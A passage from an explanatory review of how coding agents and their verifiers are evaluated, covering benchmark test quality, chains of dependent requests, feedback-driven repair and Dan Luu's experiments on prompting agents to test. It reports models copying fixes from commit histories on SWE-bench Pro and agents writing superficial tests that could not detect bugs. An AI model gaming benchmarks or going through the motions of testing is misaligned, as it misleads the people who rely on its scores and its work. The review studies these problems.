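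When hidden tests score a selection experiment, choosing the cleaner of two passing patches doesn't raise the score. Execution-free verifiers may therefore be more useful in practice than their solve rates suggest, although METR didn't test this. METR also gave the agents no chance to revise their work after feedback, which a human contributor would have, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

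### Harder benchmarks and other languages

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran *SWE-ABS* on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which covers Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The best agent scored 45.9% on Pro, against 78.8% on Verified, but the share of tasks with weak tests was similar.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Incomplete tests were the problem human reviewers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated review found them in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped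 Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

Coding agents have more room for improvement on private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from companies' own codebases, for a total of 640 runs. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the figure doesn't measure how well a verifier would choose among the runs.

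Evidence on selection outside Python is thin, apart from Lu and colleagues' study of generated tests and PatchFusion's results on Java and a multilingual benchmark. Most of the other main findings come from narrower experiments:

| Finding | Models | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Differential-verification search beats eight ordinary samples | one open model with 30 billion parameters | one simple scaffold, Python |
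| The first comparisons pay well and later votes add little | GPT-5.4 nano and three open models of up to 35 billion parameters | Python |
| Tests and a trained scorer work best together | one fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters | one scaffold, Python |
| Tests shared between runs improve selection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an open model with 27 billion parameters | one scaffold each, Python |
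| The best acceptance threshold rises with the number of attempts | one fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters | stored attempts from 2025, Python |

The size of these effects could change with frontier models, whose wrong answers pass fixed tests more often. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Researchers who run selection experiments could also publish audit results, and report coverage and the selected solve rate on both the full set of tasks and a cleaner subset.

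### When each change builds on the last

All of these benchmarks score a single change, but users often ask an agent for one change after another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests agents on such sequences with BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts a new conversation for each request and works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check its work on every request, but the agent never learns the results.

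Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. These figures measure different things, because a chain counts as complete only if the final code passes the tests for all 20 requests. If each request succeeded 95% of the time independently, only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of chains would have no failures. The drop from 95% to 51% therefore doesn't show by itself that early mistakes cause later ones. (Agents also repaired some of their mistakes before the end of the chain.)

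Better evidence comes from running the same request on different versions of the code. The next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an undetected mistake than on the developers' own code. On agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests, the success rate was only one point lower on average than on the developers' code, so the extra failures came from the mistakes rather than from agents having written the code.

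Checking is worth more in a chain of requests for two reasons. First, an undetected mistake can make later requests fail. If it lowers the success rate of each of the ten remaining requests by 10 points, it causes one more failure on average, so catching it is worth twice as much as catching the same mistake in an isolated patch. Second, small improvements compound. Raising the success rate per request from 95% to 97% raises the share of 20-request chains without failures from 36% to 54%.

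When the check happens also matters. If each attempt at a request succeeds 95% of the time, an agent with a perfect check after every request needs about 21 attempts to finish a chain of 20. If the check comes only at the end, the agent has to run the whole chain an average of 2.8 times, which takes about 56 requests.

Agents can't do this check themselves, at least not by reviewing finished code. The ten models judged implementations correctly 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The cases were hard, because the agents that wrote the faulty code had already submitted it as finished. At least one of eight attempts completed the chain 71% of the time, so generating more attempts could raise the completion rate by up to 20 points. Reviewers this weak would miss most of that gain.

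Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one round of repair. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, while an ordinary chain took a median of 182 to 739, depending on the model. The repairs also broke more existing behaviour, and the share of chains in which a passing test later failed rose by 3 to 9 points.

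The message came from the hidden tests, so it was always right. To test the effect of errors, the researchers randomly rejected some correct submissions in experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, because about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. A false rejection does less harm when it leads to a repair than when the system discards the patch.

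Making the feedback more specific again helped more than repeating it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 fixed as many mistakes after one message naming the failing tests as after about three messages that didn't name them.

Existing tests suit this kind of work because the system can rerun them after every change. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, notes that rerunning them takes few more tokens. In Anthropic's internal trials on generating structured files, a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop, but Osmani doesn't compare the grader with extra attempts.

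### Telling agents how to test

If better tests are so valuable, a user might tell the agent to use a better testing method. Dan Luu tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* The agent had to implement the Zstd compression format in the programming language Rust from the format's published specification. Luu compared 26 prompts. One gave no testing instructions, while others asked for test-driven development (writing tests before the code), fuzzing (running the program on large numbers of generated inputs) or formal proofs. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each effort setting, and a run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

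None of the instructions worked much better than giving no instruction, and test-driven development did worse. The agents mostly followed the instructions superficially. For example, to test a feature that uses four streams of data, they made all four streams identical, so the test couldn't detect a program that mixes them up.

Luu repeated the experiment in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*. The change of model mattered far more than any instruction had.

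| Model and effort | Fully correct programs | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 63% | $3.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77% | $5.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | over 99% | $1 |

Every run attempted the same task, so the formula for a single issue roughly estimates what more attempts would have achieved. Two medium-effort runs with Sol would cost $7 and produce at least one correct program about 86% of the time. That beats one extra-high run, but only if the user can tell which program is correct, and Sol's own tests were poor. With Astra, a second attempt or a check could improve almost nothing over a single $1 run.

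Astra also used the testing methods more competently. Its fuzzing, for instance, reached different parts of the code and found real bugs. Luu couldn't tell whether this made the Zstd programs more correct, because nearly all of them were already correct. On a harder task, implementing the email protocol IMAP, some instructions somewhat increased the share of fully correct programs but also raised the cost.

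The hardest task was to rebuild Pandoc, a document converter. No method produced a fully correct program, so Luu compared the share of hidden tests passed at a given cost. Many methods did better than giving no instructions, but test-driven development again did worse. The runs cost about $90,000, which paid for only 25 per method, and Luu warns that the runs without instructions may have scored low by chance.
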